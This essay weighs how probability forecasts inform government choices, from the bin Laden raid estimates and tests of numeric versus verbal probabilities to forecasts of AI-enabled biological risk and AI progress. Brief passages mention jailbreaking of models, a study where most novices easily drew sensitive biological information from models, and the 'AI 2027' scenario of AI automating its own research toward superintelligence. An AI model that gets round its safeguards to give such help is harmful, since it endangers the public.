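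A plain average makes sense here because everyone had the same evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser give a contrasting example in which two analysts both start by putting the chance of a war at 5%. One learns of secret arms imports and raises her estimate to 30%. The other learns of unannounced air force exercises and raises his to 40%. Their combined estimate should be higher than either. It would be 84% if the two clues were independent, though in practice they may not be, since a country that buys arms may well hold exercises too.

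Averaging also gives people a reason to exaggerate. An adviser who believes the probability is 80% can say 95% and raise a four-person average by almost four points. Friedman and Zeckhauser acknowledge that John may have done this, but reply that colleagues can notice exaggeration and give it less weight. Scoring people over many forecasts would be a stronger deterrent, but the bin Laden estimates concerned a single event.

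The economist John Kay, in *The Point Of Probabilities*, thinks Obama meant only that he had to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was there, and wasn't estimating a probability. Obama's complaint that he was hearing "probabilities that disguised uncertainty" supports this interpretation. But Obama also gave near-even odds twice, both times when describing how strong the evidence was.

### Would another number have changed the decision?

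A third interpretation is that Obama used "50-50" to test whether the raid was worthwhile even on cautious assumptions. Bowden told BTPM NPR that Obama decided early on that if he went ahead, he would do so on the basis of even odds. A raid that is worth its risks at 50% is also worth them at 69% or 95%, so the higher estimates would not have changed a decision to go ahead.

Only the lowest estimates could have changed Obama's mind. If B is the benefit of a raid when bin Laden is there and H is the harm when he is not, a raid is worthwhile when the probability that he is there is above H/(B + H). Obama was willing to act at 50%, so he must have thought that B was at least as large as H. An estimate of 40% would have stopped him only if B was less than 1.5 times H, and an estimate of 30% only if B was less than about 2.3 times H. His public comments suggest that he valued success very highly,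 but he never gave figures for B or H.

His advisers' views also suggest that the exact number mattered little. According to Bowden, everyone except Vice President Joe Biden favoured some kind of action, although they disagreed widely about the odds. The main dispute was over whether to send commandos or fire a small missile from a drone. Obama chose the commandos partly because they could confirm who was in the compound and collect any intelligence there. Both advantages are especially useful when the target's identity is uncertain, but they would have been attractive at any of the estimates he heard.

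President Obama, who had the most power to act, saw the probabilities and discussed them at length, but they probably did not change his decision. The fact that bin Laden was in the compound doesn't by itself show that John's 95% was a better estimate than Morell's 60%.

### Confidence and the value of waiting

Obama also had to decide whether to wait for better evidence. Hundreds of people already knew about the compound, according to Time, and a leak would have ruined the operation.

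US intelligence reports usually describe an estimate's reliability as "low", "medium" or "high" confidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that these labels don't help an official choosing between acting now and never acting. She should treat "between 40% and 80%" like 60%, unless some part of the range is more plausible than the rest. Confidence matters to an official who can wait, if it tells her how much the estimate might change in the meantime. They call this the estimate's "responsiveness".

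They describe three situations in which the current estimate is 70% but analysts expect to learn different amounts in the next month. Suppose that a successful raid is worth 100, raiding the wrong house costs 100, and not raiding is worth nothing. Raiding now is then worth 0.70 × 100 − 0.30 × 100, or 40. The value of waiting, with these invented payoffs, is as follows:

| What the analysts expect after a month | Raid now | Wait, then decide |
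|---|---|---|
| Equal chances that the estimate will be 60%, 70% or 80% | 40 | 40 |
| 5% chance of ruling bin Laden out, 75% chance of moving to 80%, 20% chance of moving to 50% | 40 | 45 |
| 15% chance of ruling him out, 35% chance of confirming he is there, 50% chance of no change | 40 | 55 |

In the first case waiting gains nothing, because the president would order the raid whatever the analysts learned. In the last case he should wait unless the chance of losing the opportunity is above 27%. The three reports can justify different decisions even though they contain the same probability. Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest that by April 2011 the agencies may have tried almost every way of learning about the compound, which would have made waiting pointless even if their confidence was low.

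A crowd forecast has the same limitation. An official can't tell from a price of 70% whether next month's news is likely to settle the question, although forecasters could estimate that too.

### Do numbers make people reckless?

Many American officials share the British objection that percentages look too precise. A 2007 US intelligence estimate avoided them because they "would imply more rigor than we intend". But words can also mislead. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) cites the example of General David Gray, who worked on the military's review of the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. Sixteen years later, he still regretted not insisting on figures, because he thought people had misunderstood the Joint Chiefs' use of the word "fair".

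In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested the objection on 407 students at two advanced military colleges and on members of the public recruited online. Most of the students were American officers at about the rank of colonel, and a quarter were civilians from intelligence and other agencies.

Participants read about a proposed hostage rescue, drone strike or programme of aid to local forces. Half saw probabilities in words and half as percentages. In one version of the hostage story, it was "likely" or 65% likely that Islamic State was holding three American aid workers at a compound in Syria. If they were there, it was "very likely" or 80% likely that special forces could rescue them alive. Participants rated their support for acting, and for waiting to learn more, on seven-point scales.

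| Group | Scenarios | Change in support for acting when probabilities were numbers |
|---|---|---|
| First college, 208 people | All | −0.10 (could easily be chance) |
| First college | Hostage rescue, middling odds | −0.92 |
| Second college, 199 people | Hostage rescue, middling odds | −0.81 |
| Public, 1,458 people | All | −0.45 |

Numbers made people more willing to wait for information. At the second college, average support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. Contrary to the objection, numbers did not make people more eager to act.

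The evidence that numbers make officials more cautious is narrower. At the first college, only one of the nine versions, the hostage story with middling odds, showed a clear effect. The experiment at the second college confirmed that result but did not test the other stories.

The words may also have made the plan sound better than the numbers did. Friedman and colleagues converted "unlikely", the chance that the hostage raid would kill or wound civilians, to 35%, although they cite earlier research in which people typically took the word to mean 16%. People in that research took "likely" to mean 69% and "very likely" to mean 85%, so readers of the words might have inferred a 59% chance of finding and rescuing the hostages, compared with 52% for readers of the numbers. Participants saw a scale showing the order of the terms, which may have reduced the difference. But the numbers could have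 produced some of the extra caution simply by correcting an overly favourable impression.

That would be a good reason to use numbers, but it also makes the test of false certainty harder to interpret, because a worse-looking plan could have hidden a small increase in trust. Both versions also stressed that the estimates were subjective and based on incomplete information. The results therefore support giving officials numbers with such a warning, but are weaker evidence about giving them a percentage on its own.

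In a second experiment, the participants estimated probabilities themselves. Officials who used numbers had Brier scores 14% worse than those who used words, mainly because they chose more extreme probabilities. The difference was not significant among people who scored better than the median. An agency could therefore ask its better forecasters for numbers without losing accuracy, and correct the combined forecast for any remaining bias before showing it to officials.

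An agency that insists on expressing probabilities in words can choose those words better. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, found that people understood the official American and British intelligence vocabularies less well than vocabularies based on evidence about how readers interpret each term.

### How sure officials are of their own judgment

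Officials compare a forecast with what they already believe, and they are probably too sure of those beliefs. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) analysed 63,130 probability judgments by 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 countries. Statements that the officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. About two thirds of those who gave numbers would have had better Brier scores if they had answered 50% to every question.

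Officials were still overconfident when they used words instead of numbers. Statements they called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time. The surveys measured quick intuitions, mostly about current facts such as military spending, and officials may do better when they have time to study a question. The Canadian analysts, whose managers reviewed their forecasts, were underconfident.

These results also make Obama's "50-50" look more reasonable. When officials in the surveys said 80%, they were right 55% of the time, and when they said 95%, 62% of the time. If his advisers were equally overconfident, he was right to reduce their estimates sharply. But they had studied Abbottabad for months, so nobody can know whether their estimates needed the same correction. Friedman and Zeckhauser's average of 69% is the right way to combine the estimates only if each adviser's number needs no correction.

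An overconfident official may also dismiss a crowd forecast. If she is 95% sure that a coup will fail, a forecast of 60% may strike her as timid or badly informed. Friedman did not test how officials respond to other people's forecasts, but he found that they could become less sure of their own. Those who spent about two minutes reading about earlier participants' overconfidence had an average Brier score of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who did not (lower is better). Each person took only one survey, so it is unclear whether the benefit lasts.

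The wording of a question also affects officials' estimates. Friedman asked some officials for the chance that the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than Islamic State, and others for the chance of the reverse. Across 280 such pairs, the two average answers added up to 110%, when the total should be no more than 100%. People seem to find it easier to imagine why a statement might be true than why it might be false. A forecasting platform could correct for this by asking half its forecasters the reverse question. If one half gives a coup a 60% chance and the other gives "no coup" a 50% chance, which implies a 50% chance of a coup, the corrected forecast is the average, 55%.

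### What to put beside the number

The experiments compared numbers with words, but an agency must also decide what else to tell the reader. In KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014), Friedman said he would have given Obama one weighted figure and a separate statement of confidence. His proposal is sensible, but it is an opinion rather than an experimental result.

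There is slightly more evidence for including reasons, since the arguments in US intelligence reports seemed to help even readers who rejected the forecasts. Reasons can also improve a plan without changing the probability, because planners can use them to decide what to prepare for, which they can't do with a bare estimate of 40%. Obama told CBS that his advisers' doubts about the raid had been "invaluable" because they made the plan sharper. When one of the helicopters went down at the compound, the team had a backup plan.

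A forecaster's track record helps officials interpret a probability. A 90% forecast from a typical official in Friedman's surveys should count as a little better than even odds, and the same forecast from the Canadian analysts should count as more than 90%. Officials therefore have good reason to want a record, but they might not use it properly. Friedman and Zeckhauser warn that leaders may judge an adviser on a handful of memorable successes or failures, and they leave the best way to use past performance to further research. A crowd platform with hundreds of scored questions would at least give leaders a better basis for judgment than a few anecdotes.

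The case for conditional forecasts also rests mostly on argument. When General Stanley McChrystal asked Obama for 40,000 more soldiers in Afghanistan in 2009, he wrote that this offered "the best prospect for success". He did not say how likely success was with or without the extra troops, so readers could not tell from his report whether the improvement justified sending them. The hostage experiment included a conditional forecast, the chance of a rescue if the hostages were there, but everyone received it in some form, so the results can't show whether it helped.

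Obama's account of the raid suggests that a conditional forecast of how likely the commandos were to return if he sent them would have been useful. His advisers argued about whether bin Laden was in the compound, but he told CBS that his "number one concern" was whether the commandos could get in and out safely. Even a perfect estimate of whether bin Laden was there would not have addressed that concern. Obama said that his confidence in the commandos' skill finally persuaded him to go ahead.

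## The 2025 forecast of AI-assisted biological risk

Participants in a 2025 study of AI and biological risk estimated the chance of a deadly human-caused epidemic, how much advanced AI would raise it, and how much safeguards would then lower it. General McChrystal left this kind of comparison out of his request for troops. The participants also predicted when AI would gain the abilities that worried them, and most were wrong by at least five years about the best-documented one. AI companies strengthened their safeguards in 2025 anyway, based on their own tests.

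### The estimates

For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then estimated the risk again, supposing that large language models had reached various levels of ability.

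| What the experts assumed | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with two safeguards in place | 0.4% |

The troubleshooting test, the Virology Capabilities Test, consists of questions about what has gone wrong in laboratory experiments. One of the two safeguards would require AI developers to keep the weights of the most advanced models private, because anyone who has a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) can run it and remove its protections. Developers would also have to make these models hard to "jailbreak", or trick into giving forbidden help. The other safeguard was a legal requirement, across major economies, that companies making custom DNA screen their customers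 and orders.

Many of the experts worked in biosecurity or had attended workshops on AI and biology, so they may have been more worried than other biologists. But the superforecasters, who had no such background, gave similar estimates. A median also doesn't show how much forecasters disagree. In a later survey by the same institute, the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

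The two middle rows of the table are also hard to reconcile. If half of non-experts could make a virus with AI's help, that would be much more direct evidence of danger than a good score on a written test, yet the median estimate was slightly lower for the virus scenario. The difference may be noise, or the experts may have been reacting more to the general idea of very capable AI than to the details of each scenario.

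### What an official could do with them

An official who hears only that the risk is 0.3% a year cannot tell whether any particular precaution is worth its cost. The last two rows of the table give her something to work with. If AI became that capable, the safeguards would cut the yearly risk by

1.25% − 0.4% = 0.85 percentage points

Suppose such an epidemic would cost $1 trillion. The safeguards would then be worth up to $8.5 billion a year. If the official thinks there is only a 10% chance that AI will become that capable, the safeguards would still be worth up to $850 million a year, plus the value of any protection they give against weaker AI. She can compare those amounts with the cost of screening DNA orders and restricting AI models.

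These figures do not isolate the effect of the safeguards, just as the price of a contract on Saudi unrest would not have isolated the effect of withdrawing American troops. Governments that all passed screening laws would probably be taking biological risk seriously in other ways too, and the forecasters may have factored that into their estimates. The safeguards themselves might therefore reduce the risk by less than 0.85 points. The 0.4% figure also combines the two safeguards, so it does not show whether screening alone would be worth paying for.

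Nobody can check such small probabilities against a single year's outcome. If 2028 passes without an epidemic, the result will barely favour a forecaster who said 0.3% over one who said 1.5%, because the first gave that outcome a 99.7% chance and the second gave it 98.5%. The forecasters' predictions about AI itself were much easier to check.

### The missed date

Most of the experts expected AI to reach the abilities in the study between 2030 and 2040. The full paper, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, reports that the median respondent expected AI to match a top team on the virology test only after 2030. The institute then worked with SecureBio, which designed the test, to measure how well teams of virologists did on it. By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could match the best of five teams. AI could probably also give strong answers to long questions about biological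 threats, another of the abilities in the study.

Other comparisons suggest this was not a fluke. METR (2026), which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reports that o3 beat 94% of expert virologists on questions from their own specialties. Anthropic's Claude models went from below the level of leading experts to well above it within a year.

A government that had planned to have its safeguards ready by the forecast date would have been more than five years late. By the panel's figures, it would have faced a 1.5% yearly risk of an epidemic during that time while believing the risk was 0.3%. Over five years at those rates, the chance of an epidemic would be about 7%, compared with the 1.5% it had planned for.

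The conditional forecast was still useful after the date turned out to be wrong. A government that had decided in advance to act when AI matched a top team of virologists could have acted in April 2025 without anyone predicting the date. Someone would have had to keep running the test on new models, but that is much easier than forecasting AI progress, which forecasters have underestimated on other tests too.

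### Why Anthropic and OpenAI acted

In May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, which it calls AI Safety Level 3. The company's safety framework requires them for any model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not established whether Opus 4 was that capable, but could no longer rule it out. The model had clearly outperformed its predecessor on relevant tests, and some outside testers thought it behaved in a qualitatively different way from any model they had tried.

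The new protections included software that monitors conversations and blocks a narrow range of harmful information. Anthropic also paid people to look for jailbreaks and made the model's weights harder to steal.

Anthropic had begun preparing before it had those test results. When it released the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it judged that the stronger protections were unnecessary but expected future models to come close to needing them soon. It therefore decided to apply them to its next, most advanced model, even if it had not yet shown that they were required. This decision did depend on a forecast, but the forecast had no published probability and was made by people who knew what their own company was building.

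OpenAI followed a similar course. On 18 June, its *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) stated that the company expected coming models to reach its "High" capability threshold, at which they could give novices with basic relevant training meaningful help in creating biological or chemical threats. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, expected some of o3's successors to reach that level, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025). A month later, the company released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. OpenAI treated the model as High, although its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that there was no "definitive evidence" that the model had reached the threshold.

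Both companies acted on a possible risk, without proof, which makes sense when the decision threshold is low. The protections use extra computing power and sometimes block legitimate scientists, but an epidemic would do far more harm.

The forecasting study does not seem to have influenced Anthropic or OpenAI. Anthropic did not mention it when announcing the new protections, and OpenAI did not mention it in its June post. In September, Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) described the company's evidence in more detail, again without mentioning the forecast. It cited the virology test and Anthropic's own experiments, in which people had up to two days to plan how they would acquire a biological weapon. Those who could use Claude wrote much better plans than those who had only the internet. The virology test may therefore have influenced Anthropic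 more than the forecast of its results did. It is unclear whether any government official has relied on the forecast.

OpenAI's treatment of o3 also shows a wide gap between the forecasters' concerns and the company's rules. The experts had associated o3's result on the virology test with a fivefold increase in risk. In June, two months after that result, OpenAI still classed o3 as below High, although it had already given the model early versions of the new safeguards. A forecast about a test score can trigger a company's safeguards only if the company's rules include that score.

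Nine forecasters on Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024) gave a 40% chance that OpenAI would report a model at High or above for these weapons by the end of 2025. OpenAI classed ChatGPT agent as High about seven months later, although it is debatable whether a precautionary classification counts. A forecast from nine people is weak evidence, but even a 40% chance would have been a good reason to start preparing.

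### Safeguards beyond the two companies

The experts' 0.4% estimate assumed much broader safeguards than two careful companies could provide. Anthropic and OpenAI could protect their own models but could not stop other developers from publishing the weights of equally capable ones. OpenAI acknowledged in June that not every developer would take the same precautions.

AI companies also could not make DNA suppliers screen their orders. Screening would help even if someone had obtained detailed instructions from an unprotected model, because that person might still need to buy the DNA. In its June post, OpenAI called for stronger screening, building on a recent US executive order. In September, Anthropic welcomed plans to strengthen it in the US government's AI Action Plan. Neither company linked screening to the forecast. The experts had also assumed that screening would be legally required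 across major economies, which American rules alone would not achieve. An official should therefore not treat 0.4% as the current risk just because AI companies have added safeguards and the United States has announced plans for screening.

The safeguards on the models also have to work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices access to several leading models and found that 89.6% reported little difficulty getting sensitive biological information. This suggests that the safeguards on most models in mid-2025 were much weaker than those the experts had been asked to imagine. The study is not a fair test of Anthropic's new protections, however, because Opus 4 came out halfway through it and only 11% of participants used that model.

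### Could AI help novices in a real laboratory?

A high score on a virology test does not prove that a model can help someone who has never worked in a laboratory. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, tested whether models help novices between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. In the study, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on harmless tasks that resemble the steps involved in making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned half to use only the internet. The others could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks.

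Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). People in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

AI may still have helped a little. The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Only nine people completed all three core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The evidence that few novices succeeded, with or without AI, is much stronger.

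### How forecasters did on the trial

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. This was a separate survey from the earlier study. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report the median predictions for the share of novices who would complete the core tasks:

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
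|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' median predictions fell between those of the other two groups. The virologists did worst, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. But the groups were small, so the differences could be due to chance.

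The forecasters greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed with AI. They may have been less wrong about how much AI would help relative to the internet. Their median predictions imply that AI would make success a little more than twice as likely, and the trial was too small to rule that out.

The earlier panel expected AI to take longer to match experts on the virology test than it did, while this panel made the opposite mistake and expected AI to be more useful in practice than it was. Assuming that forecasters always underestimate AI would not have corrected both forecasts. To do that, an official would have needed to know how closely test scores track what people can do with a model, and there was little evidence about that in 2025.

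Zhang and colleagues found a much larger benefit when the work could be done on a computer. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four question sets with expert scores. The models often did even better alone, so the novices were not using them to their full ability.

### How the result changed the risk estimates

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered a second one after seeing the trial's results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This survey's definition of a major outbreak covered laboratory accidents as well as attacks, and included outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage even if they killed fewer than 100,000 people.

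The starting figure of 0.3% is more surprising than the small fall. The forecasters gave it after o3 had matched the top team on the virology test, a result that the median expert in the earlier study had expected to raise the risk to 1.5%. The two panels had different members and answered slightly different questions, so the gap doesn't show that experts failed to follow their own forecast. The later group may have assumed that the companies' new safeguards would work. Or people may find a capability alarming when they imagine it and less so when it arrives and nothing terrible happens. If so, conditional forecasts will tend to overstate how much people will worry once the condition is met, and an official would be wise to ask for new estimates then.

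The forecasters also estimated how the results of a repeat trial with newer models would change their forecasts of the risk. If 25% of novices succeeded with AI and only 5% without it, their median estimate would rise to 0.7%. If half succeeded with AI, it would rise to 1.3%. They expected lower success rates, predicting that 7% of the AI group would succeed in a 2026 trial and 11% in a 2030 one.

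More recent evidence suggests that those predictions may be too low. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with AI and their laboratory notebooks. For one of the core tasks, the original researchers had counted 56 people in the AI group as asking for the right materials. Many had also asked for the wrong materials, and only 29 ended up using a combination and method that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 (41%) succeeded. Bad advice from the models may therefore explain many failures that looked like poor lab technique. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and think a new trial could show a larger benefit.

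The trial was thus out of date almost as soon as it was published. Luca Righetti, one of its senior authors, wrote for METR that companies had released four new leading models while it was running. The trial had taken four people over a year and cost $1.9 million. He proposes running such trials about every six months and using quicker tests in between. This plan would work only where a developer can tighten a model's safeguards after releasing it, which is impossible once the weights are public.

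Righetti also advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because the work takes months. Anthropic and OpenAI had already done this in 2025. The argument applies even more strongly to a law on DNA screening, because several governments would have to pass and enforce it before it could protect anyone.

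## Forecasts of AI progress and what governments did

AI matched a top team of virologists years earlier than the biosecurity panel expected. Other forecasters have also underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics and programming, and how quickly AI companies' revenue would grow. Governments took several steps to control AI in 2026, but most followed an incident, a demonstration or a burst of public alarm. There is no public sign that a crowd forecast prompted any of them.

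### What forecasters expected in 2022

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to four AI results that came true:

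| Result reached by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these are scored as four yes-or-no forecasts, the superforecasters' average Brier score was about 0.82 and the experts' was 0.58. Always saying 50% would have scored 0.25. But the four questions are closely related, so anyone who underestimated language models in general would have done badly on all of them.

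Across all the resolved questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, and the experts were further off on the price of clean hydrogen. Expecting slow change works well in most subjects, but it probably made the superforecasters less accurate on AI.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. Combining the participants' forecasts made them much more accurate, but still no better than the second rule. An official without a forecasting panel could therefore have done about as well by extending current trends.

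The tournament gives officials little help in deciding whose warnings to believe. Participants who did well on the short-term questions were about as worried about human extinction as those who did badly.

### The LEAP panel

In June 2025 the institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys about 340 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The experts include computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers. They explain their forecasts in writing.

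Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and is on the panel, checked some of the early forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that AI had already passed several of the levels that people expected by the end of 2026:

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | 32% (Todd's forecast, higher than most) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
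| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd's forecast, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Progress in mathematics surprised people most. LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous open questions, by 2040. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for such a result was about 2054.

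Todd had argued in March 2025 that very capable AI might arrive by 2030, so he had some reason to look for signs that others had been too cautious. But he also reports his own mistakes, including the 7% chance he gave to a Millennium Prize problem being solved by the end of 2027, and notes that most forecasters rightly expected little effect on economic growth or employment by now. A finance ministry that relied on those forecasters would have done fairly well, but an agency that relied on them to prepare for AI that could hack or do research would have been late.

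### Three scenarios and a vote

LEAP's most disputed question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. Critics objected that even the slow scenario was ambitious. In that scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a skilled person eight hours, and robots could make coffee in some homes. Someone who expected less progress still had to choose "slow".

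Part of that objection now looks weak. The slow scenario also said that AI would rarely find new and workable solutions to difficult problems, and that people would still make nearly all scientific breakthroughs. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics, which goes well beyond that scenario.

The critics had a better point about how the institute reported the answers. It had asked what share of the panel would later choose each scenario, then presented the average answer for "rapid", 23%, as the chance of rapid progress. These are different, because a forecaster who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" gives the same answer as one who sees a 23% chance that the whole panel will. The institute corrected its report, but an official who had read only the first version would have seen a probability that no forecaster had stated.

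A similar dispute followed in February 2026. The institute's summary called superforecasters the group most "bullish" about AI forecasting, because they expected AI to beat their own score on ForecastBench by 2028. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* replied that many of them thought the benchmark favoured AI and that beating their score would mean little. Good Judgment has an interest in the dispute because it sells superforecasters' work, but the institute's full report did include those doubts. Busy officials mostly read summaries, which tend to leave out such qualifications.

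### What the panel expected in 2026

The ninth LEAP survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, was closer to the questions that governments face. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the median expert's estimates of the chance that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity:

| By | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
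|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute describes this as a fivefold difference, but by 2030 it is more than twelvefold. For an official, the next few years therefore depend even more on how fast AI improves, which is what forecasters have been worst at predicting.

The panel also considered smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event by 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. If such an event occurred, there was a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives

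0.62 × 0.25 = 15.5%

That is a high probability for a disaster within five years, but it's hard to use for planning. If the event costs $100 billion, the expected loss by 2031 is $15.5 billion, which would justify an expensive precaution. If it kills 50 people and does no other damage, and each life is valued at $10 million, the expected loss is only about $78 million. An official would need separate forecasts for the two kinds of event before deciding how much to spend.

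Experts and superforecasters both gave a median 50% chance that by 2030 the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds. Experts put the chance at 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034. Those who expected an early restriction cited Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as evidence that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Others thought such voluntary restraint would make government action unnecessary, or that governments would regulate how people used AI rather than its release.

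Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This did not count as a restriction on release because the models had already been released. The question's wording was reasonable, since forecasters need to know what counts, but someone who read the 50% as the chance of any serious government intervention would have been misled.

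### "AI 2027", a forecast by five people

The AI forecast known to have reached the most senior official is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which was written by five people rather than drawn from a crowd. It described how AI companies might automate their own research and go on to build superintelligence, AI better than the best humans at everything. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI. The five authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AI to reach human level, but their median dates were somewhat later. The most likely year can still be improbable, for example if it has a 20% chance and every other year has less.

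In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July they raised this to about 75%. Todd puts overall progress at 70% to 90% of the predicted pace and considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts. *AI 2027* underestimated how much the largest AI company would earn, predicting $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

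The scenario's team graded its own predictions, and the 65% mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data centres. The scenario's central claim is that AI will speed up AI research, and the team estimated that this effect had reached only about 17% of the predicted level at that point.

Outside forecasters who had doubted the scenario have become less dismissive. FutureSearch, an AI forecasting company, had favoured a date around 2032, and the scenario's authors later moved their own dates towards it. In April 2026, two of them brought their dates forward by about a year and a half, partly because the length of task that AI could complete was doubling every four months instead of every five and a half. FutureSearch now finds an "unnerving" number of parallels between the scenario and real events.

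Five people wrote the scenario together, so its success did not come from averaging independent estimates. Luck may have helped, because many people published AI forecasts in 2025 and some were bound to do well. But Kokotajlo had published an earlier scenario in 2021 that readers could check, so an official had some reason to take this one seriously at the time.

The "AI 2027" team and the LEAP panel now disagree by decades. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean comparison of AI forecasts, reports that LEAP's median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) is 2050. LEAP defines AGI as AI that outperforms experts in the top tenth on 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times what a person costs. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that the "AI 2027" team gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will match or beat the best human experts at virtually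 every mental task by the end of 2027. This is a harder standard than LEAP's. LEAP collected its answers in April and May, before the autumn's results in mathematics, so its median may have moved earlier since.

Karthik Tadepalli thinks the "AI 2027" team has changed its forecast too quickly. The new evidence behind the forecast, a METR report on Anthropic, concerns AI speeding up AI research. Many people who forecast later dates already accept that this could happen, but think a shortage of data about other kinds of work would then hold AI back. The report has no evidence about whether it would. The team has the better recent record of forecasting how fast AI improves, but no one's forecasts of what happens after AI automates its own research can be checked yet.

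### Who in government saw the forecasts

Vice President JD Vance says he has read "AI 2027". The columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo about it on 15 May 2025 (Douthat, 2025, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*). Vance later told Douthat, in an interview that RealClearReligion (2025) listed on 21 May, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." Douthat asked whether the US government could pause AI development if it became dangerous. Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on.

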